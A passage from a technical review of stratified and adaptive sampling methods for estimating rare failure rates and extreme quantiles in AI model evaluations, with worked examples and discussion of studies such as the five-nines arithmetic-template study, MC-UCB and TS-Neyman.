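|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1 | no tests in ordinary use, biased estimate |
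| 0.1 | 10 | 1.004 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.02 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| 1 (proportional) | 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

At λ = 0.2, an evaluator with correct rates loses 2%, and one with a badly wrong guess still needs fewer than half the tests of proportional allocation. At λ = 0.5, the wrong guess does slightly better than the correct rates, because two errors happen to offset each other in this example: proportional allocation gives ordinary use too many tests, and the wrong guess gives it too few. Any λ between 0.1 and 0.5 seems defensible here, with higher values for evaluators who have little reason to trust their guesses.

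### The five-nines study

Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how concentrated a language model's failures can be. They built nine templates from GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Each template has slots for names and numbers, and varying them produces roughly 100,000 problems. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each problem, they took a majority vote over K answers and counted a wrong winning answer or a tie as a failure.

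About 82% of gpt-oss's failures on a juggling problem came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, the model correctly halved 168 balls to get 84, but then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. For Qwen, 86% of failures on one recipe template occurred when the number of cups of water in the ratio was 1, because the model unnecessarily converted cups into teaspoons. Gemini repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43 in a problem about harvesting fruit.

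Even when 82% of failures fall on one value, oversampling that value saves less than might be expected. The juggling template has 31 possible fractions, so 2/7 appears in about 3% of the problems. The gain formula with W = 1/31 and A = 0.82 gives a saving of a factor of about 3. The measured savings for that model and template ranged from 2.4 to 5.4, depending on the settings.

Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to learn where to sample, instead of fixing strata in advance. They start by drawing every slot value with equal probability. After each round of tests, they calculate how often each value occurs among the failures, weighting each failure to correct for earlier changes to the sampling probabilities. They then move the probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. After ten rounds, they use a defensive mixture with λ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 to restore some uniform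 sampling, and estimate the failure probability from the reweighted failures.

The method aims to sample each input in proportion to its real frequency times its failure probability. Applied to strata, this rule gains nothing over a simple random sample, as the previous section showed. Applied to individual inputs, it is optimal only if each one always fails or never does, because a probability of 0 or 1 equals its own square root. For inputs that fail sometimes, the optimal rule uses the square root of the failure probability, by the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument. Majority voting moves failure probabilities towards 0 or 1, which helps to explain why the savings grow with the number of votes, K. For Qwen on one template, the saving rose from 3.7 times with 4 votes to 16.4 times with 16. Kim and colleagues expect less benefit without voting.

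The largest saving was 156 times, for Gemini on the harvest template with 16 votes. That template has nine values for one factor and sixty for the other, so the troublesome product 35 × 43 makes up one problem in 540. With 4 votes, the saving there was only 1.06 times. With 16 votes but λ raised to 0.3 or 0.5, the saving was 85 or 83 times respectively, so the defensive part reduces the saving more when the learned distribution is nearly perfect. No other combination of model and template gave a saving of more than about 17 times, and some gave none.

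The study's lowest positive estimate of a failure rate is 0.017%, seventeen times the five-nines level in its title. The rates of most interest lie between about 0.01% and 0.1%, and the 156-fold case has a failure rate of 0.095%. Nine of the 27 combinations of model and template produced no failures in 100,000 problems, and Kim and colleagues left them out of the comparison of savings, although an evaluator would need the method most for these cases, which are the most reliable.

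Kim and colleagues also reused answers, drawing with replacement from a store of 16 to 40 per problem, depending on the model, instead of running the model again. This let them repeat each evaluation 100 times, but the repeated draws aren't new evidence about the model. They report savings only for settings whose 99% intervals contained the reference value in 98% to 100% of the repetitions, which someone with a single evaluation can't check. They also count one "inference" per problem regardless of the number of votes, so with 16 votes the model runs 16 times as often as reported, though the ratio between the two methods stays the same.

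The cross-entropy method updates its sampling probabilities using the failures found in each round, so a round with no failures leaves them unchanged. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, a uniform round of 10,000 tests finds no failures 90% of the time, and ten such rounds in a row find none 37% of the time. In that case, the evaluator has run 100,000 tests using only uniform sampling.

### Setting the rates from a surrogate

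A surrogate, meaning a quick-to-compute model or score that predicts which inputs are likely to fail, can guide sampling before the first failure appears. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) set out the steps for image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. The evaluator predicts how well the classifier will do on each image, groups images with similar predictions, decides how many to label in each group and combines the results with weights. This needed about a tenth as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but saved none on another dataset. Proportional allocation gave reliable improvements, and Neyman allocation sometimes added more. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that proportional stratification hardly helps with rare failures, because its saving can't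 exceed the highest failure rate in any stratum, and a good surrogate raises that limit by grouping likely failures together.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) keeps the proportional split between strata and uses the surrogate only within them, to make inputs with suspicious scores more likely to be selected. With 100 labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, random sampling had about nine times the mean squared error of this method. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata produced a 1.65-fold gain over random sampling. On a second set of digits, adding strata reduced the gain from 3.4-fold to 2.2-fold. The error rates in these tests ranged from 0.44% to 18.9%, well above those in the running example.

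They reject Neyman allocation as generally infeasible, because estimating the variance in each stratum would take many labels. That seems too pessimistic for an evaluator with rough prior knowledge, since guesses within a factor of 10 keep the variance of the overall estimate within three times the minimum. If the scores in the running example differed between the three strata but not within them, their method would reduce to proportional allocation, which has 5.2 times the minimum variance.

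*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs every day to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. An item's chance of being sampled grows with its number of views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant added to the score ensures that every viewed item can be sampled, and reweighting corrects the estimate for the unequal sampling probabilities. If the risk model gets worse, the confidence intervals widen but the estimate remains unbiased. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4.

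Finding more failures doesn't mean measuring their rate more precisely. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ W_h p_h)² ≤ (Σ W_h² p_h / a_h)(Σ a_h p_h).

The left side is p², the first factor on the right is nearly n times the variance, and the second is the failure rate in the sample. So as long as failures are a small part of the sample, the variance can't fall by a larger factor than the failure count rises. This bound, derived here, is often loose. In the running example, compared with proportional allocation, Neyman allocation yields 18 times as many failures and lowers the variance by a factor of 5.2. Splitting the sample into equal thirds yields 29 times as many failures and lowers the variance by a factor of 3.9. Sampling in proportion to W_h p_h yields 72 times as many failures but doesn't lower the variance.

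Dobi and colleagues also monitor an effective sample size, which shrinks as the weights become more uneven. It can mislead here because their formula treats the weights as unrelated to the outcomes, whereas the design deliberately relates them. For Neyman allocation in the running example, the formula gives 72% of the actual sample size, which suggests a loss of precision when there is a fivefold gain.

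Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a smaller language model as the surrogate. It answers every question ten times, and they group the questions by how much its answers differ in meaning. The number of questions to label in stratum h is then proportional to

N_h · (√(q_h(1 − q_h)) + 0.75),

where N_h is the number of questions in the stratum and q_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation.

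The constant 0.75 makes this rule a defensive mixture with λ = 0.75/(0.75 + σ̄), where σ̄ is the average of the square roots, weighted by stratum size. The square root never exceeds 0.5, so λ is at least 60%, and no label can count for more than 1.67 times its weight in a plain count. This limit guards against a problem Liu and colleagues found when they first tried weighting individual questions by the surrogate's uncertainty. That method did no better than uniform sampling, because questions that the surrogate wrongly predicted to be easy received enormous weights.

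Their method reached the precision of uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels across four benchmarks, 22.9% on average. In one comparison, its mean squared error was 83.7% of the error under uniform sampling, against 91.4% for proportional allocation and 82.8% for Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. Better guesses of the standard deviations would therefore have reduced the error very little. But models fail fairly often on these benchmarks, whose answers a program can check. With standard deviations as small as those in the running example, a constant of 0.75 would make the allocation 99% proportional and lower the variance by only about 9%, so for rare failures the evaluator should choose λ directly.

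The surrogate also costs money to run. Kalton and Anderson cite advice from the statistician W. Edwards Deming that a first screening is worthwhile only if the second measurement costs at least six times as much, and preferably forty times or more. A small model that answers each question ten times easily meets this condition when an expert grades the large model's answers, but it may not when a script grades them.

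### False alarms in the safe stratum

All these designs assume that the evaluator labels failures correctly. Suppose instead that an automated judge catches a fraction r_h of the real failures in stratum h and wrongly flags a fraction f_h of the good outputs. The weighted estimate then has the expected value

Σ W_h [r_h p_h + f_h(1 − p_h)].

The allocation shares don't appear in it. More tests, or a different split, only make the estimate settle more firmly on the wrong number.

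The judge from the first section raises a false alarm on one good output in a thousand. If it misses no failures, its false alarms on ordinary use alone add 9 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimated failure rate in the running example, which is almost eight times the true rate for all use. To keep the error below 10% of the true rate, the judge could raise at most about one false alarm in 85,000 good outputs.

The false alarms also distort the allocation. If the evaluator uses the judge's rates in Neyman's formula, the shares become 88%, 9% and 3%, close to proportional allocation, because the judge's errors make the large safe stratum look highly variable.

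When the judge's error rates are known, a standard correction subtracts the false-alarm rate f from the measured rate and divides by r − f. Dobi and colleagues describe this as an option but prefer to monitor the judge's errors over time. The correction is impractical for very rare failures because the measured rate and f are nearly equal, so a small error in f can greatly change the result. In the example, the evaluator would need to know f to within about 10⁻⁵, which would take about seven million human-labeled outputs.

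Checking every flag by hand takes much less work. With 100,000 tests split by Neyman's rule, the judge flags about 310 outputs, of which about 210 are real failures. A person can read all the flagged outputs and remove the false alarms from the estimate.

Human labels can also correct the judge without people reviewing every flag. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues have an automatic rater score a large sample and people label a small one. They use the average difference between the rater's scores and the human labels on the small sample to correct the estimate from the large one. They do this separately in each stratum, because a rater may be reliable on factual questions and poor on open-ended ones, and they choose how heavily to rely on the rater in each stratum. Fogliato and colleagues point out that Neyman's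 rule still applies to such corrected estimates if the standard deviation of the difference replaces the standard deviation of the failures.

How much this helps depends on the stratum. For the judge in the example, with an unlimited supply of automatic scores, weighted optimally, the correction removes about 91% of the variance in the sensitive category. In ordinary use, where the evaluator has the most outputs to check, it removes about 1%, because only one in a hundred flagged outputs is a real failure.

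Reviewing a judge's flags doesn't recover the failures it missed. Kalton and Anderson similarly warn that in medical screening, even a small proportion of missed cases in a large group that passes the screen can be a sizeable part of the total. Estimating how many failures a judge misses is itself a rare-event problem. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of random labels needed to measure the fraction of failures caught is inversely proportional to the failure rate. If a judge catches 80% of the failures in the running example, measuring that fraction with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take about 540,000 human labels.

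## Learning the allocation while sampling

The best allocation of tests across strata depends on the failure rates being measured, so evaluators usually estimate these rates from the first tests and use the estimates to allocate later ones. Rough estimates are good enough for this unless they are zero, as they are at first for most strata when failures are rare.

### A pilot followed by a plug-in rule

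The simplest procedure has two stages. The evaluator first runs a pilot in every stratum and computes √(p̂_h(1 − p̂_h)) from the observed failure fractions. Under a plug-in rule, the evaluator then uses these estimates in Neyman's formula as if they were the true standard deviations, and allocates the remaining samples so that the totals match the formula as closely as possible. A stratum that already has more than its share gets no more samples.

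Zhao (2023), in *Adaptive Neyman Allocation*, works out how large the pilot should be. The paper studies experiments with a treatment group and a control group, which are mathematically equivalent to two strata of equal weight. Suppose the pilot uses T^α of T observations. If one group hardly varies, the pilot observations spent on it are mostly wasted, which raises the variance by a fraction of about T^(α−1). If both groups vary, errors in the estimated standard deviations raise it by a fraction of about T^(−α). The two losses are equal at α = 1/2, so the pilot should have about √T observations. Zhao also shows that with M stages, where stage m ends after about T^(m/M) observations, the excess variance falls to a fraction of about T^(−(M−1)/M).

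This advice doesn't work for rare failures. With a budget of T = 100,000 tests, a pilot of √T is 316 tests, or about 105 per stratum in the running example. A pilot this small finds no failure in any stratum 34% of the time, and it finds no ordinary-use failures 99.9% of the time.

Zhao's proof assumes that each group's kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, stays bounded as the experiment grows. For a pass-or-fail test with a small failure rate p, the kurtosis is about 1/p. His guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − (κ₁ + κ₀)T^(−ε), where κ₁ and κ₀ are the two groups' kurtoses and ε is below 1/8. If one group's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is above zero only when T exceeds 10³².

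### The empty pilot

A pilot of 200 tests in a stratum with a failure rate of 0.001 has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of finding no failures. The estimated variance is then zero, so the plug-in rule allocates no more tests to the stratum. By the rule of three, the pilot would need about 3,000 tests to bring the chance of finding no failures below 5%.

In the running example, suppose the evaluator uses 10,000 of 100,000 tests for a pilot divided equally among the strata. The pilot produces about 33 failures in the sensitive category, but 69% of the time it produces none in the other two strata. When that happens, the plug-in rule assigns all 90,000 remaining tests to the sensitive category. The final estimate is about 1.00 × 10⁻⁴, with a computed standard error of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. The true rate of 1.18 × 10⁻⁴ is more than five of these standard errors away, but the evaluator would see no sign of the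 error in the data.

A chance failure in the pilot can distort the split in the other direction. One ordinary-use failure gives an estimated rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is thirty times too high. If the pilot also finds no tool-use failures, the plug-in rule assigns about 94% of the tests to ordinary use.

Abandonment also biases the estimate, even though every individual test is a fair draw from its stratum. Take a single stratum with true failure rate p. The evaluator runs m pilot tests and continues to n tests only if at least one fails. The pilot failures contribute mp/n to the average estimate, because they are divided by n whenever there are any. The later tests contribute (n − m)p/n, but only if the evaluator runs them. The expected estimate is therefore

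E(p̂) = p · [m/n + (1 − m/n)(1 − (1 − p)^m)].

With m = 100, n = 1,000 and p = 10⁻⁴, the chance of a failure in the pilot is just under 1%. The bracket comes to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00995 = 0.109, so the average estimate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, a ninth of the true rate. The estimate is zero in 99% of evaluations and averages 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the true rate, in the other 1%. Overestimates this rare would have to be larger to offset the zeros, but the 900 extra tests run after a pilot failure lower them.

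The problem doesn't show up in the mean squared error, which is 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ for this rule and 10⁻⁷ for an evaluator who always runs all 1,000 tests. By this measure, abandoning the stratum looks about five times better than testing it, for the same reason that L'Ecuyer's trivial estimator, which always returns zero, can do better than direct counting.

### Quotas, smoothing and separate pilots

A minimum quota keeps some tests going to every stratum, whatever the pilot finds. Suppose a stratum ends with n₁ tests after an empty pilot and n₂ tests after a pilot with failures. If pilot failures are unlikely, the same calculation gives

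E(p̂)/p ≈ 1 − m(1/n₁ − 1/n₂).

Without a quota, n₁ = m, and the ratio is about 0.1 with the numbers above. If the evaluator runs 400 more tests even after an empty pilot, n₁ = 500 and the ratio rises to 0.9. The remaining bias depends on the size of the pilot relative to the guaranteed minimum, so it is negligible when the pilot is small and the quota is large. The defensive mixture is one way to set the quotas.

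Hahn, Schneeweiss and Wang (2025), in *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation*, address the same problem in medicine. Experts check patient records in waves, using Neyman's formula to set how many records to draw from each stratum in the next wave. They note that a stratum is no longer sampled once its allocation falls to zero, which might introduce bias, so they suggest a minimum number of records per stratum. Their simulations use a minimum of 10 in waves of 100.

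They also suggest measuring the spread by the median absolute deviation, which fluctuates less in small samples. That would be a mistake for rare failures, because when fewer than half of the tests in each stratum fail, the median result is a pass and the median distance from it is zero, so every stratum appears to have no variance. Simple random sampling often did about as well as Neyman's rule in their simulations, but overall success rates ranged from 40% to 80%, where Neyman allocation offers little gain.

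Smoothing adjusts the estimated rate instead of the number of tests. With x_h failures in n_h tests, the evaluator uses (x_h + 1)/(n_h + 2), as if one extra test had passed and one had failed. A stratum with no observed failures then has an estimated rate of about 1/n_h and a standard deviation of about 1/√n_h, so Neyman's formula keeps allocating tests to it. The smoothed rate should be used only for allocation, because in the final estimate one imaginary failure among 60,000 ordinary-use tests would add 0.9/60,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 13% of the true total.

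The bias disappears if the evaluator leaves the pilot out of the final estimate and runs at least one new test in every stratum. The pilot then determines only how many new tests each stratum gets, and the failure fraction among the new tests is unbiased however many there are. Discarding a pilot that used 10% of the budget raises the variance by about 11%. Jourdain and Etoré think it a pity to waste those observations. An evaluator can keep them without bias by fixing the weights in advance, such as 10% for the pilot fraction and 90% for the later fraction in every stratum. Pooling all the tests causes bias because the weights then depend on the pilot results.

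### Updating in batches

Jourdain and Etoré prefer to update the allocation many times and use every observation in the estimate. Their algorithm works in batches:

1. For the first batch, set every stratum's standard deviation to 1, which makes the split roughly proportional. For later batches, compute the standard deviations from all results so far.
2. Assign one compulsory test to every stratum.
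3. Divide the rest of the batch by Neyman's formula, using the estimated standard deviations. If all of them are zero, divide it proportionally.
4. Run the tests, update the weighted estimate and start the next batch.

They also give a second version of the third step, which takes account of tests already run. It chooses the new tests to minimize the estimated variance at the end of the batch. Strata that already have too many tests, or whose estimated variance is zero, get only the compulsory test.

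Both versions reach the Neyman shares in the long run. The estimate's error, multiplied by the square root of the number of tests, approaches a normal distribution with the smallest possible variance. This requires a finite variance, at least one stratum whose results vary, and batches whose average size grows without limit, so that the compulsory tests become a negligible part of the budget.

The compulsory tests guarantee that each stratum eventually gets as many observations as it needs, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the evaluator in the running example uses batches of 1,000. The split stays proportional until a test fails, and the first failure has an 85% chance of coming from the sensitive category. If it does, and nothing else in that batch fails, the sensitive category is the only one with a positive estimated variance, so it gets 998 of the next 1,000 tests. Ordinary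 use then gets one test per batch, and at that rate its first failure would take about 100,000 batches on average.

### An optimistic index

*Adaptive Strategy for Stratified Monte Carlo Sampling* (Carpentier, Munos and Antos, 2015) avoids this by treating a stratum with few samples as more variable than those samples indicate. The idea comes from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The player wants to find the machine that pays best, while the evaluator wants to balance sample sizes across strata, but both must decide how many trials to use for learning.

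Their algorithm, MC-UCB, starts with two tests in each stratum. After that, the next test always goes to the stratum with the largest index

B_h = (W_h/n_h) · (ŝ_h + 2β/√n_h),

where ŝ_h is the estimated standard deviation. Under Neyman allocation, W_h s_h/n_h is the same in every stratum, so testing wherever this ratio is largest moves the sample sizes towards the optimum. The added term 2β/√n_h is an exploration bonus. Carpentier and colleagues choose β so that, with high probability, the true standard deviation is below the sum in brackets for every stratum throughout the evaluation. For results between 0 and 1, β can be √(5 ln n), where n is the whole budget.

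Carpentier and colleagues measure performance by regret, the amount by which the mean squared error exceeds the minimum achieved by an evaluator who knows the standard deviations. They assume sub-Gaussian results, meaning that large deviations are about as unlikely as under a normal distribution or even less likely. Pass-or-fail results always qualify. Logarithmic factors aside, they prove two limits for budgets that are large enough:

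- The regret is at most of order n^(−3/2), times a factor that grows as the smallest Neyman share shrinks.
- It is also at most of order n^(−7/6), whatever that share is.

The minimum error is of order 1/n, so the relative loss vanishes in both cases as n grows. They believe these are the first results for adaptive stratified sampling that bound the actual mean squared error at a finite budget. Other analyses, including Zhao's, bound a proxy, Σ W_h² s_h²/n_h, computed from the sample sizes the rule produces. The proxy leaves out the dependence between sample sizes and results, which caused the bias above. That dependence can also make errors in different strata correlated. Carpentier and colleagues show that the correlations cancel when results are symmetric around their mean, which improves the second limit to n^(−4/3). Results are extremely asymmetric when failures are rare, so this improvement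 doesn't apply.

The limits are too loose to be very useful at realistic budgets. With the paper's constants, the limit on the proxy's excess falls below the minimum variance only after about 10¹¹ tests in the running example. The algorithm may do much better than its limit, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Carpentier and Munos (2012) prove in *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* that for any rule there are problems with K equal strata on which the proxy exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times K^(1/3) n^(−4/3). In their proof, half of the strata fail 50% of the time, and each of the others has a small failure rate of either μ/2 or 3μ/2. If μ is small enough for the budget, no rule can reliably distinguish the two rates, so any rule gives many of those strata too many or too few tests. Ignoring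 constants, the hardest μ is (K/n)^(2/3), about one in a thousand for three strata and 100,000 tests.

Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, prove a much faster rate, of order K ln(n)/n², for estimating a classifier's accuracy. The estimator's variance is flat near the optimal split, so an error of order 1/√n in the shares raises it by a fraction of about 1/n. They prove this rate for a similar optimistic rule and for a plain plug-in rule that spends a fixed fraction of the budget on its pilot. Their proof assumes that the variances within strata stay above a fixed positive level. They say that the results also hold without this assumption, but Carpentier and Munos's lower bound rules that out if one constant must cover every failure rate. The assumption is harmless when a classifier errs 5% of the time, but at a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ the level has to be very low,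 and the constant in the bound grows as the level falls.

### Posterior sampling

TS-Neyman, the algorithm from Morikawa and colleagues, replaces the fixed bonus with random draws. It is a form of Thompson sampling, a method that guesses the unknown quantities at random, in line with the evidence so far, and then acts as if the guess were true. It begins with at least two tests per stratum. Before each further test it does the following:

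1. For every stratum, draw a variance v_h at random from a distribution that represents current beliefs about it.
2. Compute the drop in overall variance that one more test would bring if v_h were right, W_h² v_h/[n_h(n_h + 1)].
3. Run the test in the stratum with the largest drop and update its distribution.

With known variances, the second step is the exact greedy rule from the section on Neyman allocation. The beliefs come from a convenient model that treats results as normally distributed. Its prior has two settings, a scale s₀² and a strength ν₀, and each draw is

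v_h = [ν₀s₀² + (n_h − 1)ŝ_h²] / χ²,

where χ² is a chi-square random number with ν₀ + n_h − 1 degrees of freedom. A small sample gives widely scattered draws, so a stratum that looks unimportant after a few tests still gets another chance now and then.

Morikawa and colleagues prove that the shares converge to the Neyman shares with probability one. The variance proxy approaches its minimum, and the estimate becomes normally distributed with the same variance as if the evaluator had known the optimal split from the start. The theorems assume a fixed number of strata, independent results that arrive one at a time, and a positive variance in every stratum, but the results don't have to be normally distributed. The theorems give no rate of convergence, so an evaluator can't use them to work out how many tests a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would require.

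Rare failures make the formula simpler. With x_h failures in n_h tests, (n_h − 1)ŝ_h² is close to x_h, and the chi-square number is close to n_h once n_h is large. The draws therefore lie near

v_h ≈ (ν₀s₀² + x_h)/n_h.

Under this approximation, derived here, TS-Neyman treats each stratum as if it had shown ν₀s₀² additional failures. After 1,000 tests the draws vary by only about 4.5%, so by then their randomness adds little exploration. The failures added by the prior keep TS-Neyman sampling a stratum where no failures have been observed, as in a smoothed plug-in rule.

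The choice of prior therefore matters more for rare failures than the paper's check suggests. Morikawa and colleagues varied ν₀ from 0.5 to 5 and s₀² from 0.25 to 4, making the prior equivalent to between an eighth of an imaginary failure and 20, and the mean squared error stayed within 6% of the optimum. But the estimates in that check had standard errors of about 0.17, so the outcomes did not resemble rare failures. They also offer a default that sets s₀² to the pooled variance of the pilot, which is zero if the pilot has no failures. Every draw is then zero until something fails, and afterwards the stratum with the failure gets all the tests.

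### The split before the first failure

Optimistic and smoothed rules differ in their details but give the same split while nothing has failed. Suppose all estimated standard deviations are zero, so that the rule has only an allowance A/√n_h for each. In MC-UCB, A is 2β. In a smoothed rule it is about 1, and in TS-Neyman about √(ν₀s₀²). Neyman's formula makes n_h proportional to W_h times the standard deviation, which here means W_h/√n_h. Multiplying both sides by √n_h gives n_h^(3/2) proportional to W_h, and so

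n_h proportional to W_h^(2/3).

The constant A cancels when each power is divided by the sum of all three. In the running example the powers are 0.932, 0.201 and 0.046, which gives 79% for ordinary use, 17% for tool use and 4% for the sensitive category. This result requires the rule to update its allowances during sampling, because a single pilot fixes them at values determined by the pilot sizes. The allowance must also be added to the standard deviation. Yu and colleagues add theirs to the variance instead, which makes n_h proportional to W_h^(4/5) and gives 84%, 13% and 2%.

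The two-thirds split uses no information about failure rates. In the running example, its variance is 1.8 times the minimum, compared with 5.2 times for proportional allocation, and it finds failures 3.5 times as often as proportional allocation does. These gains depend on the rare category being the dangerous one, but the loss is small if it isn't. Each stratum's share is at least its weight divided by Σ W_k^(2/3), so the variance is at most Σ W_k^(2/3) times the variance under proportional allocation. This factor is at most the cube root of the number of strata. With the running example's weights, the variance increases by at most 14%, whatever the failure rates are.

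The split persists long after the first failures. The allowance A/√n_h stays larger than the true standard deviation, about √p_h, until

n_h = A²/p_h.

A rule with A = 1 therefore needs about 1/p_h tests in a stratum, enough to expect one failure, before the data affect the allocation as much as the allowance does. That is 100 tests in the sensitive category, 10,000 in tool use and 100,000 in ordinary use. For MC-UCB with a budget of 100,000 tests, A is about 15 and A² about 230, so the corresponding numbers are 23,000, 2.3 million and 23 million. The evaluator runs out of tests long before the failure rates have much influence on the allocation.

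The rule of three suggests that such a large bonus is unnecessary, since it limits the standard deviation of a stratum without failures to about 1.7/√n_h. MC-UCB's bonus is nine times as large because it has to cover every stratum and every moment of the evaluation with very high probability. The following table shows where the rules stand after 100,000 tests if failures arrive at exactly their expected rates:

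| Rule | Ordinary / tool / sensitive | Variance relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 90% / 9% / 1% | 5.2 |
| Two-thirds power | 79% / 17% / 4% | 1.8 |
| MC-UCB, β = √(5 ln n) | 78% / 17% / 5% | 1.6 |
| One imaginary failure per stratum | 68% / 17% / 15% | 1.03 |
| Neyman, known rates | 60% / 19% / 21% | 1 |

The rule with one imaginary failure comes within 3% of the optimum, although the expected number of failures from ordinary use is still below one by then. An actual evaluation would do somewhat worse, because failures arrive irregularly. These calculations also use the variance proxy, so they leave out any bias from choosing sample sizes based on the results.

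### How TS-Neyman performed

In June 2026, Morikawa and colleagues compared TS-Neyman with several other rules on simulated populations, for budgets of 100 to 2,000 tests. The five strata held 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% of the population. In the pass-or-fail version their error rates were 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%. The comparison used mean squared error divided by that of an oracle, meaning Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations:

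| Rule | Simulated pass-or-fail errors | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Gradient-based rule | 1.17–1.32 | 0.97–1.11 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Two-stage plug-in | 3.8–38 | 1.3–16 |
| Greedy plug-in | 4.7–79 | 1.8–34 |

The greedy plug-in rule updates its estimates after every test but adds no allowance for their uncertainty, so it can permanently stop sampling a stratum after a tiny pilot. If it stops sampling only the safest stratum, which holds half of the population, the overall estimate is too low by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, and more tests in the other strata don't correct this error. The squared error is about five times the oracle's variance at 2,000 tests, and losing the next two strata as well would raise that ratio to about 79.

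Morikawa and colleagues trained a text classifier on part of CivilComments, a public collection of online comments, and treated the test portion as the population. They sorted the comments into five strata by the classifier's confidence, and the error rate ranged from 31.2% in the least confident stratum to 2.1% in the most confident. They replayed the sampling 500 times at each budget. With 2,000 labels, the oracle allocated 703 to the least confident stratum, TS-Neyman 695 and the greedy plug-in rule 1,506. The greedy rule's relative error roughly doubled whenever the budget doubled, as expected if its bias stays constant while the oracle's variance shrinks. TS-Neyman's relative error of 0.90 at the smallest budget is probably noise, since 500 replays leave an uncertainty of several percent and no rule should reliably beat the oracle.

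Equal allocation was at most 21% worse than the oracle on CivilComments, so learning the split could not improve on it much there. The gradient-based rule, which guarantees every stratum a minimum chance of selection, did about as well as TS-Neyman. This suggests that continued exploration matters more than the method of exploring. Morikawa and colleagues advise combining adaptive allocation with minimum quotas, because a rule that minimises overall variance may give very few tests to a small group that matters for safety or fairness.

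A larger pilot made the greedy rule much more accurate when outcomes were continuous. With two pilot observations per stratum, its mean squared error was 1.7 times the oracle's on normally distributed outcomes and 3.0 times on uniform ones. With five, it matched the oracle almost exactly. Five pass-or-fail tests can't help in the same way at a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, because all five almost always pass.

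None of these experiments tests failure rates near 10⁻⁴. Error rates in the two pass-or-fail comparisons range from about 2% to 35%, so even the safest stratum fails twice as often as the sensitive category in the running example. The study includes some sparse data, since the safest simulated stratum should produce less than one error at the smallest budget under the oracle's split, but the other strata soon produce many errors. At 2,000 tests, the safest stratum gets about 700 and produces about 14 errors. A stratum with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ would need about 140,000 tests to produce as many.

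## Allocation for extreme quantiles and fitted tails

When tests return a severity score, such as the length of a response, the money an agent loses or a harm score from a grader, the evaluator may want to estimate an extreme quantile, such as the score that only one use in a million exceeds. The best split of tests across strata depends on how extreme the quantile is, so a split that works well for events that happen once in 5,000 uses can be inefficient for events that happen once in a million.

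### From exceedance probabilities to quantiles

The exceedance probability P_h(y) is the probability that a random test from stratum h scores above y. Across all deployment use, the exceedance probability is P(y) = Σ W_h P_h(y), where W_h is the deployment weight of stratum h. The target quantile is the level y* at which P(y*) equals a chosen small number q, such as 10⁻⁶. To estimate y*, the evaluator computes the fraction of scores above each level in every stratum, sums these fractions weighted by W_h to get a curve P̂(y), and finds the level at which the curve falls to q.

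Sampling error in the curve shifts that level. Near y*, the true curve falls with slope −f(y*), where f is the probability density of the scores over all use. If the estimated curve is too high by d, it reaches q about d/f(y*) too far out. The estimate ŷ is therefore off by about [P̂(y*) − P(y*)]/f(y*), which gives

Var(ŷ) ≈ Var(P̂(y*)) / f(y*)².

*Controlled Stratification for Quantile Estimation* (Cannamela, Garnier and Iooss, 2008) states this large-sample result for the distribution function, 1 − P(y), whose estimate has the same variance as P̂(y).

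The density depends on the system and its users, but not on how the evaluator splits the tests. The evaluator therefore only has to minimise Var(P̂(y*)), which is Σ W_h² P_h(1 − P_h)/n_h with every P_h taken at y*. This is the problem that Neyman allocation solves, with "scores above y*" in place of "fails", so the best split is

n_h proportional to W_h √(P_h(y*)(1 − P_h(y*))).

When every exceedance probability is small, this is the square-root rule for failure rates. But the exceedance probabilities change with the level by different factors in different strata, so no single split is best for all levels.

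### How the split changes with the level

Suppose that 99% of inputs have scores with exceedance probability x⁻⁴ and the other 1% have scores with exceedance probability x⁻², for levels x of 1 or more. The tail of the small stratum is heavier, meaning that its exceedance probability falls more slowly. This invented example gives:

| Level x | Exceedance probability, all use | Heavy stratum's share of exceedances | Its best share of tests |
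|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 75 | 8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 99 | 1 in 970,000 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 91% |

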